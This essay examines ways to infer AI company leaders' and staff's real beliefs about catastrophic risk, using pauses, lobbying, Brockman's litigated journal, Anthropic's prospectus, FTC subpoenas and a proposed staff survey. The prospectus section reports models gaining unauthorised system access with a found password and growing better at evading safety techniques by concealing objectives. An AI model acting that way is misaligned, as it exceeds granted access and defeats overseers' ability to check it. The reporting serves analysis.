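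Anthropic's other new measure is to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next. This produces a longer delay in the same model of AI progress because the wait applies again to every new frontier model. If the company kept doing this while AI took over AI research, the median delay would be about two weeks for the full automation of that research and about four weeks for the automation of nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get a similar 37 days for the arrival of superintelligence, but they used the same model of AI progress, so their result doesn't independently confirm these estimates. They contrast such figures with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had earlier said could greatly reduce the risk.

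Two or three days is the right figure for judging the delay as a way to slow AI down. But Anthropic's stated aims were security and alignment, and six weeks might be enough to close an important gap in how it protects its model weights, though nobody outside the company can tell yet.

The delay is ambiguous evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe because it required little sacrifice and had several possible purposes. They might have delayed because they feared catastrophe, or only because they feared that a competitor would steal a product worth billions. Less than two weeks earlier, more than 100 protesters had gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, so the announcement may also have been an attempt to win back critics. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, Archimedes,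 wonders whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent those weeks refining them anyway. Jacob Young replies that someone would blow the whistle on a fake pause, which is plausible but assumes that staff feel safe doing so.

The delay would be better evidence of Anthropic's beliefs if outside evaluators working inside the company confirmed that the training run was ready to start in November. It would also be better evidence if Anthropic extended it in January because the alignment work was unfinished, even though a rival had just released a stronger model. Anthropic would then be putting its standard ahead of its lead, which would be much harder to explain as publicity.

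### Public positions and lobbying

A researcher can compare what a company publicly says the rules should be with the laws it drafts or supports. The researcher lists the company's public positions with their dates, finds the bills, amendments and testimony it has supported, and checks these against the positions clause by clause. General statements such as "we support regulation" are useless for this, because a company can support regulation while opposing every strong version of it.

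On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main AI bill before Congress. About six weeks later Amodei set out his own principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Lifland and Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes long passages from them. Readers can compare the bill with these principles on the points that had drawn criticism.

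| Issue | Anthropic's draft bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Evaluators would need no licence | Government agencies, or organisations they license, should test models |
| Blocking a model | The government would have to show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The government should be able to block a release or internal training that presents an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process |
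| State laws | The bill would override some of them | States should be free to go further in most areas |

On all three, the public position is stricter. In October, Anthropic replied about the clause on state laws, saying that the wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Careless drafting could explain that clause, but it is a less plausible explanation for the others, since requiring proof of imminent catastrophe in court is a deliberate choice about who bears the burden of proof.

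That choice still doesn't show what Anthropic's leaders believe about the danger. They may have wanted strong rules and drafted what they thought Congress would pass, or wanted weak rules and sounded tougher after the draft leaked. They may also have changed their minds. The revised bill will be better evidence than the essay, because legislators can enact it.

Political spending raises the same difficulty. Canelakes reports that Anthropic gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Someone worried about catastrophe would want such laws, but so would a large company that could afford to comply more easily than its smaller competitors. Support for a rule is the most convincing evidence of worry about risk when the rule would hurt the company more than its rivals. A limit on using AI to build better AI would hurt Anthropic more if it is ahead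 in that work.

Positions can also shift with the political climate. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has compiled statements by company leaders, including Sam Altman. In 2023 he urged senators to introduce federal licensing, but in 2025 he told Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI. He may have become less worried, but the government had changed too, and OpenAI had far more to lose from a slow approval process.

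### How competition hides what leaders believe

Signers of *Pacing the Frontier* say that no developer can realistically slow down alone, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports industry insiders saying that the race may be incompatible with safety. If they are right, a company's decision to keep building is very weak evidence of how dangerous its leaders think AI is.

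The condition s > a / b shows why, because it depends only on the *ratio* of the two risks. Leaders who put the risk at 20% under their own control and 40% under a rival's should continue if s is above one half. Leaders who put the risks at 0.2% and 0.4% should continue under the same condition, though they think the risks are a hundred times smaller. Profit gives both groups another reason to continue.

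If the leaders of two companies each believe that their own AI would be half as dangerous as the other's, both companies will race, and both sets of leaders will sincerely say that they are making the world safer. Afterimage, another commenter on the delay, guesses that Amodei puts the risk very low, possibly under 1%, if Anthropic reaches superintelligence first with him in charge. Such a figure is speculative, but it would be consistent with both his 25% estimate of things going badly overall and his decision to keep building.

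The level of risk starts to matter when companies can slow down together. Suppose an enforceable agreement would halve the risk and cost each company $100 billion. For that money, leaders who believe the risk is 20% would get a reduction of ten percentage points, while those who believe it is 0.2% would get a tenth of a point, so the first group has a far stronger reason to sign. For now, companies can praise such an agreement without paying for it, since none is on offer. Their leaders would reveal more if governments proposed a finished text, with inspections and a starting date, and they had to decide whether to lobby for or against it.

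## Private papers and statements made under legal duty

A company's decisions rarely reveal the reasons behind them, but the people who made the decisions sometimes wrote the reasons down. Someone writing a diary isn't trying to impress the public, so sensitivity bias and strategic communication should affect it much less than they affect a survey or a speech. Witnesses in court and companies selling shares know that the public is listening, but they can face legal penalties for saying something false. Outsiders see such material in five main ways.

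| Route | Who chooses what outsiders see | What discourages falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Court disclosure | Lawyers for each side, within limits set by the judge | The writers didn't expect outside readers |
| Sworn testimony | The lawyers asking the questions | Prosecution for perjury |
| Securities filings | The company and its lawyers | Lawsuits by investors |
| Regulators' demands | The regulator, if it publishes anything | Penalties for hiding or altering documents |
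| Leaks | The leaker | The writers didn't expect outside readers |

Testimony under oath is better evidence of facts than of motives. To prove perjury, a prosecutor has to show that the witness knew the answer was false, which is nearly impossible when the question is about motive. But witnesses under oath admit facts they would probably never volunteer in an interview. During his trial against OpenAI in April and May 2026, Elon Musk conceded under cross-examination that his company xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's technology to train its models, according to The Next Web's *Musk tried to settle the OpenAI case two days before trial*.

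### Greg Brockman's journal

Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it at least $38 million. He sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, alleging that they had turned a charity into a source of private wealth. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal through *discovery*, the process in which each side of a US lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The journal runs to hundreds of pages, and the public did not know it existed until January 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud*.

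The disputed entries date from 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit and its founders were arguing about whether to create a for-profit company. In one, Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, reports that he wrote this days after telling Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. Tom's Hardware quotes another entry from the court files, written after a meeting with Musk about the nonprofit commitment, in which Brockman wrote that the "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp", meaning a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. He added that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", because "if, three months later, we're doing B-Corp, then it was a lie". Swift (2026), in *Diary of OpenAI co-founder threatens trouble in looming US trial against Musk*, reports that he also wrote that it would be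 "morally bankrupt" to cut Musk out of a conversion.

Musk's lawyers presented the entries as evidence that OpenAI's leaders had reassured him so he would keep donating while they planned a business that would make them rich. They also had a 2017 email in which Altman, after Musk had threatened to stop donating, said he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. On 4 May 2026 Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was now worth almost $30 billion. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him why he had not given most of it to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

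Brockman had to read entries from his journal aloud on the stand. He called the experience "very painful" but said he wasn't ashamed of any of the entries (Belanger, *OpenAI president Greg Brockman testifies in Musk lawsuit*). He also testified that he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit (Yuan, 2026, *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit*). OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) accused Musk of cherry-picking from the journal. OpenAI also published a longer excerpt of Musk's 2017 remarks, in which he too talked about turning the nonprofit into some kind of company.

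The entry about a lie is ambiguous. Someone planning to deceive Musk could have written it, but so could someone refusing to make a promise he expected to break. OpenAI didn't become a B-corp three months later. It created its first for-profit arm in 2019 and became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. In a more damaging line, Brockman wrote that Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", conceding that Musk would have a fair complaint if they went ahead without him.

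The question about $1 billion is decent evidence that Brockman wanted to be rich and thought about it while deciding what OpenAI should become. It doesn't show how much this mattered compared with his other reasons, and many people want both to do good and to be paid for it.

None of these entries is about whether AI is dangerous. Musk's claims were about money and promises, so his lawyers looked for those subjects. Some emails released through the litigation do discuss danger and motive. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. Some researchers now give the same reason in interviews for building something they fear. Altman's private email fits his public warnings of that year, but it is less private than a diary. He wanted support from Musk, who was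 rich and known to be afraid of Google's AI.

### What the court decided

In January 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to end the case without a trial. She wrote in her order, quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), that Brockman's notes "could be read to suggest that Brockman intended to deceive". At that stage a US judge has to interpret disputed evidence in favour of the side that wants a trial, so she was deciding only what a jury might reasonably conclude. The Next Web left out "could be read to" and reported that the entries "suggest Brockman intended to deceive", which makes it sound as if the judge had reached that conclusion herself.

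Musk then dropped his fraud claims on the Friday before jury selection. The Next Web's *Brockman’s diary called it a lie. Now a jury will hear it* explains that fraud would have required proof of intentional deception, while the two remaining claims, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, were more about outcomes. The nine jurors could only advise the judge, who would make the final decision.

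OpenAI won the verdict in May because Musk had missed the time limit for suing. Deciding that required establishing when he knew enough to sue, but not what Brockman wanted in 2017, so the verdict is no evidence that OpenAI's founders had pure motives. The court also did not treat the journal as a confession.

### How private papers mislead

The biggest problem is that opposing lawyers choose the passages. Suppose a mostly public-spirited diarist sounds greedy in 2% of entries and a mostly greedy one in 20%. If each journal has 500 entries, the first will contain about 10 greedy-sounding entries and the second about 100. A lawyer who needs five to read to a jury has a 97% chance of finding them even in the first journal, so those five hardly help to tell the two diarists apart. A random sample of 50 entries from each journal would help much more, because it would include about one greedy-sounding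 entry from the first and ten from the second.

The remedy is to read everything, or a random sample, but outsiders can rarely do either. They can at least check quotations against the court files. The Next Web printed Brockman's 2017 entry as "I cannot believe that we committed to non-profit", where Tom's Hardware has "cannot say that we are committed". The Next Web's wording is apparently wrong, and it could mislead anyone judging his honesty, because it makes him seem to regret a promise already made rather than hesitate to make one.

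A diary also records passing moods. Someone may write about a billion dollars on a bad evening and never think of it again. The sentence about truly wanting the B-corp is less likely to reflect a passing mood, because Brockman presents it as a conclusion. A wish is probably more than a mood if it appears in entries months apart and in what the person did afterwards.

The entries were also nearly nine years old by the trial. The man who wrote them wondered in 2017 how to reach $1 billion. He now has almost thirty times that, and may have quite different reasons for working. Old papers are good evidence of why someone started building AI, but much weaker evidence of why they continue.

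Finally, people write less down when they expect strangers to read it. In 2023 federal judge James Donato found that Google had let employees' chats delete themselves when it had a legal duty to keep them. Brockman read his journal in court, which gives other executives a strong reason not to keep one. If a company's candid messages become scarce soon after the first lawsuit, that isn't good evidence that its staff stopped having doubts.

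### Comparing private and public documents

Historians of the oil industry use a more systematic method. They label a company's private and public documents on one subject by the same rules, then compare the results. The best-known example is *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*, by Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes (2017). Supran and Oreskes read the documents after ExxonMobil responded to accusations of deceit by telling people to read them for themselves.

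They collected 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications, and 36 paid advertisements in *The New York Times* written like editorials. They checked whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused, that it was serious, and that it could be solved. A document could also do both or take no position.

| Type of document | Share acknowledging that climate change is real and human-caused |
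|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed publications | 83% |
| Internal documents | 80% |
| Advertisements | 12% |

Of the ExxonMobil advertisements that took a position on human-caused climate change, 81% expressed doubt. Supran and Oreskes concluded that the company had misled the public.

The company called the study inaccurate and its authors activists. A more specific and serious objection was that Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. Many of the advertisements were Mobil's, while most of the internal papers and the science were Exxon's, so the contrast might show only that two companies disagreed. Kimberly Neuendorf, an expert on this kind of analysis whom ExxonMobil hired, also objected that Supran and Oreskes had labelled the documents themselves, knowing what they hoped to find. In 2020 Supran and Oreskes answered the objection about the merger by adding more advertisements and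 analysing the companies separately. They concluded that Exxon, Mobil and the merged company had each misled the public.

A similar study of an AI company could test the charge that talk of extinction is marketing. If the company exaggerates the danger, its private papers should show less concern than its public statements. If it hides the danger, they should show more. Sincere people would sound much the same in both, apart from tone. The study would need:

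- private documents that no opponent selected, ideally a random sample from a complete archive;
- public documents from the same company, the same years and people of similar rank, so that a worried safety team isn't compared with an optimistic sales department;
- separate labels for whether a document acknowledges catastrophic risk, gives a probability, attributes the risk to the company's own models, and offers a reason for building them;
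- at least two coders who don't know which hypothesis is being tested, with their agreement published.

It would be harder to keep the coders from knowing whether a document was private, because internal chats don't read like press releases. If 80% of public documents and 60% of private ones acknowledged a serious risk, about 80 independent documents of each kind would usually be enough to detect the difference. Replies in the same email thread aren't independent, so they shouldn't each count as a separate document.

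Nobody has an archive of private papers for a frontier developer. The exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI come closest, but lawyers chose them for a case about corporate structure. They might help a researcher compare what OpenAI's founders said about money and control in public and in private, but they would be of little use for studying how dangerous the founders thought AI was.

### Risk warnings in a prospectus

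A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, Form S-1, that lists the risks to investors. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft on 1 June 2026, and OpenAI announced its own a week later (Wehner, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, 2026). Anthropic's filing became public on 26 October. OpenAI hasn't yet published a prospectus. It now expects to sell shares in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

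Anthropic's risk section has about 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Length alone doesn't mean much, because the runner-up in that comparison, at 50,400 words, is a quantum computing company. The content is more unusual. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the central sentence: "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that sufficiently advanced AI, without appropriate safeguards, could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

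That sentence gives no probability and doesn't commit Anthropic to sharing the concern. Evan Hubinger's post in September was much more direct. Mowshowitz complains that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

The law helps to explain both the warning and its wording. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a false or misleading registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The company can therefore lose a great deal by omitting a risk. Including one does it almost no harm, since investors expect a long list and hardly ever sue because a warning was too gloomy. Lawyers respond by including nearly every risk, in language that is hard to prove false.

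The choice of verb is more informative. In a 2015 case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion in a registration statement can count as false if the company doesn't sincerely hold it. "We believe" therefore carries a legal risk that "concerns have been raised" does not, since Hubinger and others had raised concerns. Anthropic does write "We believe" when it predicts that AI will rapidly transform every sector of the economy. Its leaders may be surer of that prediction than of the concerns, or a lawyer may just have been cautious about which sentence might end up in court.

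Liability makes companies more candid about past events, since American courts have let investors sue companies that described such events as mere possibilities. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One model used a password it had found to become an administrator and viewed someone's personal information. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic also says its models have got better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Investors' lawyers could check the first disclosure, and to some extent the second, against the company's records, so these disclosures are better evidence of what Anthropic knows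 than the sentence about humanity is of what it fears.

The prospectus is also evidence of why the company builds AI. Anthropic tells investors that its success depends largely on having the best frontier models, and concedes that capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. These disclosures make it harder to argue that commercial pressure is only an excuse the company offers to critics. But the prospectus describes company policy, and a founder might have entirely different personal reasons for accepting that policy.

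The threat of a lawsuit gives companies little incentive to be honest about the risk of extinction, because no investor would be left to sue. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing includes little about the risks to everyone else. That is a fair criticism of the filing as a public warning, but the form is meant for disclosing risks to investors.

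Comparing the June draft with later versions, and with Anthropic's correspondence with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which reviews these filings, might show which warnings Anthropic wrote unprompted and which it added or strengthened after officials asked questions. The Commission normally publishes such correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect. Anthropic's took effect on 18 November, so the letters could appear from the middle of December.

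### The Federal Trade Commission's subpoenas

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These subjects relate much more directly to beliefs about danger than anything in Musk's lawsuit. For example, a record of an internal argument about whether a model was safe to release could show what the people involved thought before they knew the outcome.

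The law keeps most of what the FTC collects this way confidential, so outsiders may not see any of it unless the agency goes to court. Its lawyers would then select the most damaging passages, as Musk's did. The FTC can also order companies to supply information for a study of their industry. It did this in 2024 for partnerships between AI developers and cloud companies, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and its staff published a report a year later. A similar study of safety records could report how often staff raised serious concerns before a release and how often managers delayed the release, without naming anyone or waiting for a trial.

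## Combining the methods on one question

All the methods can help answer whether most technical staff at frontier developers privately think an AI catastrophe is at least 10% likely. Nobody has asked a representative sample of those staff, so answering the question requires either combining weaker evidence or running a new study.

### Fixing the question

The first step is to define "catastrophe". The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold, more than 10% of humanity dying within five years, would be easy to recognise, but it leaves out a future in which AI takes control and kills few people. ESPAI's question about extinction or severe disempowerment includes that future, though respondents have to decide what counts as severe. The version with a hundred-year limit is the better choice here, mainly because it provides a baseline. Of the published researchers who answered it, 41% gave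 a probability of at least 10%.

The words "at least" matter because people like round numbers and many answer exactly 10%. Grace and colleagues describe the same results in one place as the share giving "greater than" 10% and in another as the share giving "10% or higher". For the question about losing control of AI, only "10% or higher" can be right. The median answer was 10%, so at most half of the answers were above 10%, but the reported share is 51%. That 51% must therefore be the share of published researchers who gave at least 10%.

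*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) provides a usable list of frontier companies for defining the population: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. "Technical staff" can mean employees who build, train or test those companies' frontier models, which leaves out contractors, sales teams and most executives. "Most" means more than half of these employees counted together, so companies with more of them influence the answer more.

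The survey should run within a single fortnight. Jacob Coxon's resignation in September set off what Axios called an online panic, and a survey that began before such a week and ended after it would mix answers given in two different moods.

### What each method can contribute

| Method | Whose beliefs it reaches | Credence or motive | Main bias and likely direction | Cost | Checked against a known truth? |
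|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of published researchers | Authors of papers, few of them frontier staff | Credence | Wording and non-response; direction unclear | About $100,000 in payments | No |
| Anonymous staff survey | Staff who trust the organiser | Either | Worried people volunteer; too much concern | Moderate | No |
| Employer's own poll | Staff the employer selects | Credence | Fear of managers; too little concern | Low | No |
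| Indirect questions | Anyone who would take a survey | Either, as a yes or no | Careless answers; results drift towards 50% in Warner's design | A much larger sample | Yes, with conflicting results |
| Interviews | People who trust the interviewer | Both | Referral by worried friends, flattering reasons; too much concern, too noble a motive | Weeks of work | No |
| Scored forecasts | Panel members, few of them frontier staff | Credence | No useful score for distant disasters; direction unclear | $2,000 per expert per year in LEAP | Only on short-term questions |
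| Markets and bets | Traders, in proportion to their money | Credence | No payout after extinction; too little concern | Almost nothing | Only on short-term questions |
| Signed statements | Signers | Agreement with a text | Vague wording, colleagues' example; too much concern | Low | No |
| Resignations | One person | Both | Grievance or publicity; too much concern | Low for the observer | No |
| Spending, careers and company policy | Staff or leaders | A mixture | Competition and pay; too little concern | Low | No |
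| Private papers | People caught up in a lawsuit | Mostly motive | Opposing lawyers choose passages; too selfish a motive | Very high without a court order | No |
| Prospectuses | The company and its lawyers | Neither directly | Lawyers list every risk; too much concern | Low | Past incidents only |

The last column is nearly empty because there is no official record of what people believe. The tests of indirect questions concerned facts, such as how people had voted, and even those results are hard to generalise. Rosenfeld and colleagues chose Mississippi counties where the "no" vote had been unexpectedly high, so that many people would have something to hide. Direct questions would probably do better elsewhere. Höglinger and Jann, who found no advantage in indirect questions, knew of only eleven earlier studies that had compared individual answers to such questions with the truth.

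A survey of credences is even harder to validate, because researchers can only compare it with other measurements of the same credences, so it's important to know how reliable each measurement is.

### Weighing evidence with likelihood ratios

The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is the chance of seeing it if one hypothesis is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the other is true. By Bayes' rule,

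odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

When people at a company warn about extinction, either they mostly believe what they say or the warnings are marketing. The percentages in this table are invented to show the method, and readers who disagree with one can replace it and see how much the result changes.

| Evidence | Chance if sincere | Chance if marketing | Likelihood ratio |
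|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive warns that AI could kill everyone | 60% | 50% | 1.2 |
| One of the people who warn, chosen at random, anonymously gives at least 10% | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Within a year, one of them resigns over the risk and forfeits equity | 4% | 0.5% | 8 |

The executive's warning would be common whether or not such warnings are sincere, so it raises a starting estimate of 50% only to 55%. The resignation would be rare in either case, but it is the strongest evidence because it is eight times as likely if the warnings are sincere. Multiplying the three ratios gives 28.8, which raises the same starting estimate to 97%.

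We can multiply the ratios only if the items are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. Suppose the anonymous respondent was the person who later resigned. Someone who gives up shares over the risk would almost certainly have given a high figure in the survey, even at a company where nearly everyone else was doing marketing. Given the resignation, the chance of that survey answer might be 95% under one hypothesis and 90% under the other, a ratio of about 1.06 instead of 3. The combined ratio then falls to about 10 and the probability to 91%.

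A shared source can weaken the evidence even more than that. For example, a campaign group may have looked for worried insiders and publicised all three items. If there is a 20% chance that it would have found three such items even at a company doing marketing, the combined ratio can't exceed 1/0.2, or 5, and the probability can't exceed 83%.

However, a small minority of sincere people could account for an executive's warning, a resignation like Coxon's and perhaps even the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, so these items have ratios close to 1 on the question about most staff. Anonymous answers from a random sample are much more useful. If 100 staff answer and 60 of them give at least 10%, each of those 60 answers multiplies the odds that the true share is 60% rather than 40% by 1.5, and each of the other 40 divides those odds by 1.5. Together, the answers multiply the odds by 1.5²⁰,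 or more than 3,000.

That ratio would be overwhelming if the sample were sound. But suppose there is a 10% chance that the survey attracted too many worried people and would have produced the same result even if the true share were 40%. The ratio then drops to just under 10. Another 10,000 answers collected in the same way could not raise it above 10, because the same bias might affect them all.

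### Agreement between methods with different faults

Adding a different method could bring the combined ratio close to 100 if that method gives the same answer and also has a 10% chance of misleading us, but for an unrelated reason. Someone who began at 50% would move to 91% after the survey and 99% after both.

Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, based their standard for psychological tests on the same idea. They called agreement between very similar methods reliability and agreement between very different methods validity, with many degrees in between. They wanted at least two clearly distinct methods to agree, because any score partly reflects the method that produced it. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy correlated at only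 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The classmates' ratings probably largely reflected whether they liked the child.

For this reason Campbell and Fiske also required a measure's results to differ from those of measures of other things. A survey of AI staff about AI risk could also ask for the probability of a nuclear catastrophe in the same format. If people's answers about AI predicted their answers about nuclear catastrophe better than they predicted how worried the same people sounded about AI in interviews, the survey might mostly be measuring a tendency to give high probabilities.

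Agreement between results is most convincing when their likely biases point in opposite directions, as Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2017) argue in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, a paper on studying the causes of disease. An employer's poll probably understates concern, because staff may fear their managers, and a survey by a whistleblowing charity probably overstates it. If both found that most staff were worried, fear of managers couldn't explain the employer's result. If the employer found that 30% were worried and the charity found 70%, the true figure would probably be somewhere in between.

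Lawlor and colleagues also warn that several analyses of one dataset don't count as different methods, because they share its errors. Tom Adamczewski's reanalysis of ESPAI can therefore confirm the organisers' calculations but can't show whether their respondents were typical.

The existing results don't yet agree in the required sense, because the studies measured different things. ESPAI's medians of 5% and 10% come from published researchers, LEAP's 10% assumes rapid AI progress, and 20 of the 25 people in Field's interviews named a severe risk without giving its probability.

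Independence is also easy to overestimate. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues treat expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power as independent, and argue that the signal is stronger because all three have moved towards earlier dates. They acknowledge that all the methods have significant limitations. But the people behind these methods read one another's forecasts and watched the same AI systems improve, so the agreement deserves less weight than three separate confirmations would.

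When methods disagree, Campbell and Fiske suggest considering three explanations: both methods may be inadequate, one may measure something else, or there may be no single trait to measure. All three are possible for AI staff. An engineer might put the risk at 15% on a form, never think about it at work, and tell her sister not to worry. She may not have a settled opinion, in which case better anonymity wouldn't reveal one.

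Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about risk. A wide spread of answers within one company could therefore accurately reflect what people there believe.

### A study that could answer the question within a year

Triangulation works best when researchers plan it in advance. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* recommends choosing complementary approaches, running them together and interpreting the results together. The study below could start now and be published by the end of November 2027, with the main survey running over two weeks in May.

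The five companies would give lists of their technical staff to an independent verifier, such as a university survey centre, which would invite 4,000 people chosen at random from the lists. An open link would be cheaper but could badly distort the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees surveyed before a Harvard event gave a mean probability of 50.5% on a question adapted from ESPAI, where the mean was 16.2%. The paper attributes the gap partly to self-selection, though the wording, answer format and year also differed. If a company refused to cooperate, the verifier could compile names from papers and professional profiles, but would miss staff who appear in neither.

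The verifier would give each participant a one-time token with a blind signature, and a separate organiser would collect the answers. Staff would pick up tokens in the first week and use them in the second, so that nobody could use timing to link a person to an answer. The verifier could pay $200 when someone collects a token, and send reminders to people who haven't, without seeing anyone's answers.

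Suppose 2,000 people respond, which is half the sample. That would be an excellent response rate compared with ESPAI's 15%, but the other half would still be missing. The verifier would then choose 300 non-respondents at random and offer them $1,000 each, using a separate batch of tokens so that the organiser could distinguish the groups. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom tried a small version of this after their survey of 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that they chose 28 non-respondents at random and urged them by personal email to respond, and three did. If 210 of the 300 replied this time, the results would represent 85% of the original sample instead of 50%.

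If 60% of the first respondents gave at least 10%, the first survey alone would suggest a clear majority. But if only 45% of the later respondents did, the combined estimate would be 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 45% = 52.5%, with a margin of error of about four points, which is too close to 50% to establish a majority. With a response rate as low as ESPAI's, the follow-up would represent most of the staff, so the organisers should cut almost anything else before the follow-up.

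They would randomly divide the first 2,000 respondents among four versions of the question:

- 800 people answer ESPAI's question with the hundred-year limit, as do all 210 people in the follow-up.
- 400 people estimate the chance that AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, at some point before 2100.
- 400 people answer the ESPAI question in the form "1 in X", after reading examples of rare events.
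- 400 people toss two coins, as in the earlier example of Warner's method, with group A now meaning everyone who gives the ESPAI outcome at least a 10% chance.

The coin version has a margin of error of about ten points, so it could detect only widespread concealment. Its advantage on this question is that careless answers can make a majority look smaller but can't turn it into a minority. The organisers should still explain the procedure in detail and check that respondents understand it. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2020) tested both precautions in *Can detailed instructions and comprehension checks increase the validity of crosswise model estimates?* because they suspected that misunderstanding was causing false admissions.

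After the survey, researchers would interview 40 volunteers who had given a percentage, ten from each of four ranges: below 1%, 1% to 9%, 10% to 29%, and 30% or more. Volunteers would leave contact details on a separate form that recorded their range but none of their other answers. AIWI already lets people book interviews under an email alias, and these volunteers could do the same. Interviewers would ask what outcome people had pictured and how they had arrived at their percentage. They would then ask which people thought was more likely, that outcome or drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. If many people who had written 10% or more chose the ball without hesitation, their percentages would be too loose to take literally.

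The organisers should publish their rules for interpreting the results before anyone answers.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The combined estimate is above 50% by more than its margin, the "1 in X" version also finds a majority, and the interviews support the percentages | Most technical staff give at least 10% |
| The combined estimate is below 50% by more than its margin, and the coin version isn't clearly higher | Most do not |
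| The coin version is at least 11 points above the direct question | Staff are hiding concern, and direct surveys understate it |
| The percentage version finds a majority, but the "1 in X" version finds few people at 1 in 10 or above | Many staff have no settled credence |
| The combined estimate is within its margin of 50% | About half do, and "most" is the wrong word to argue over |

Paying participants would cost a little over $600,000. It would be harder to persuade five competing companies to hand over their staff lists for a survey whose results they couldn't veto.
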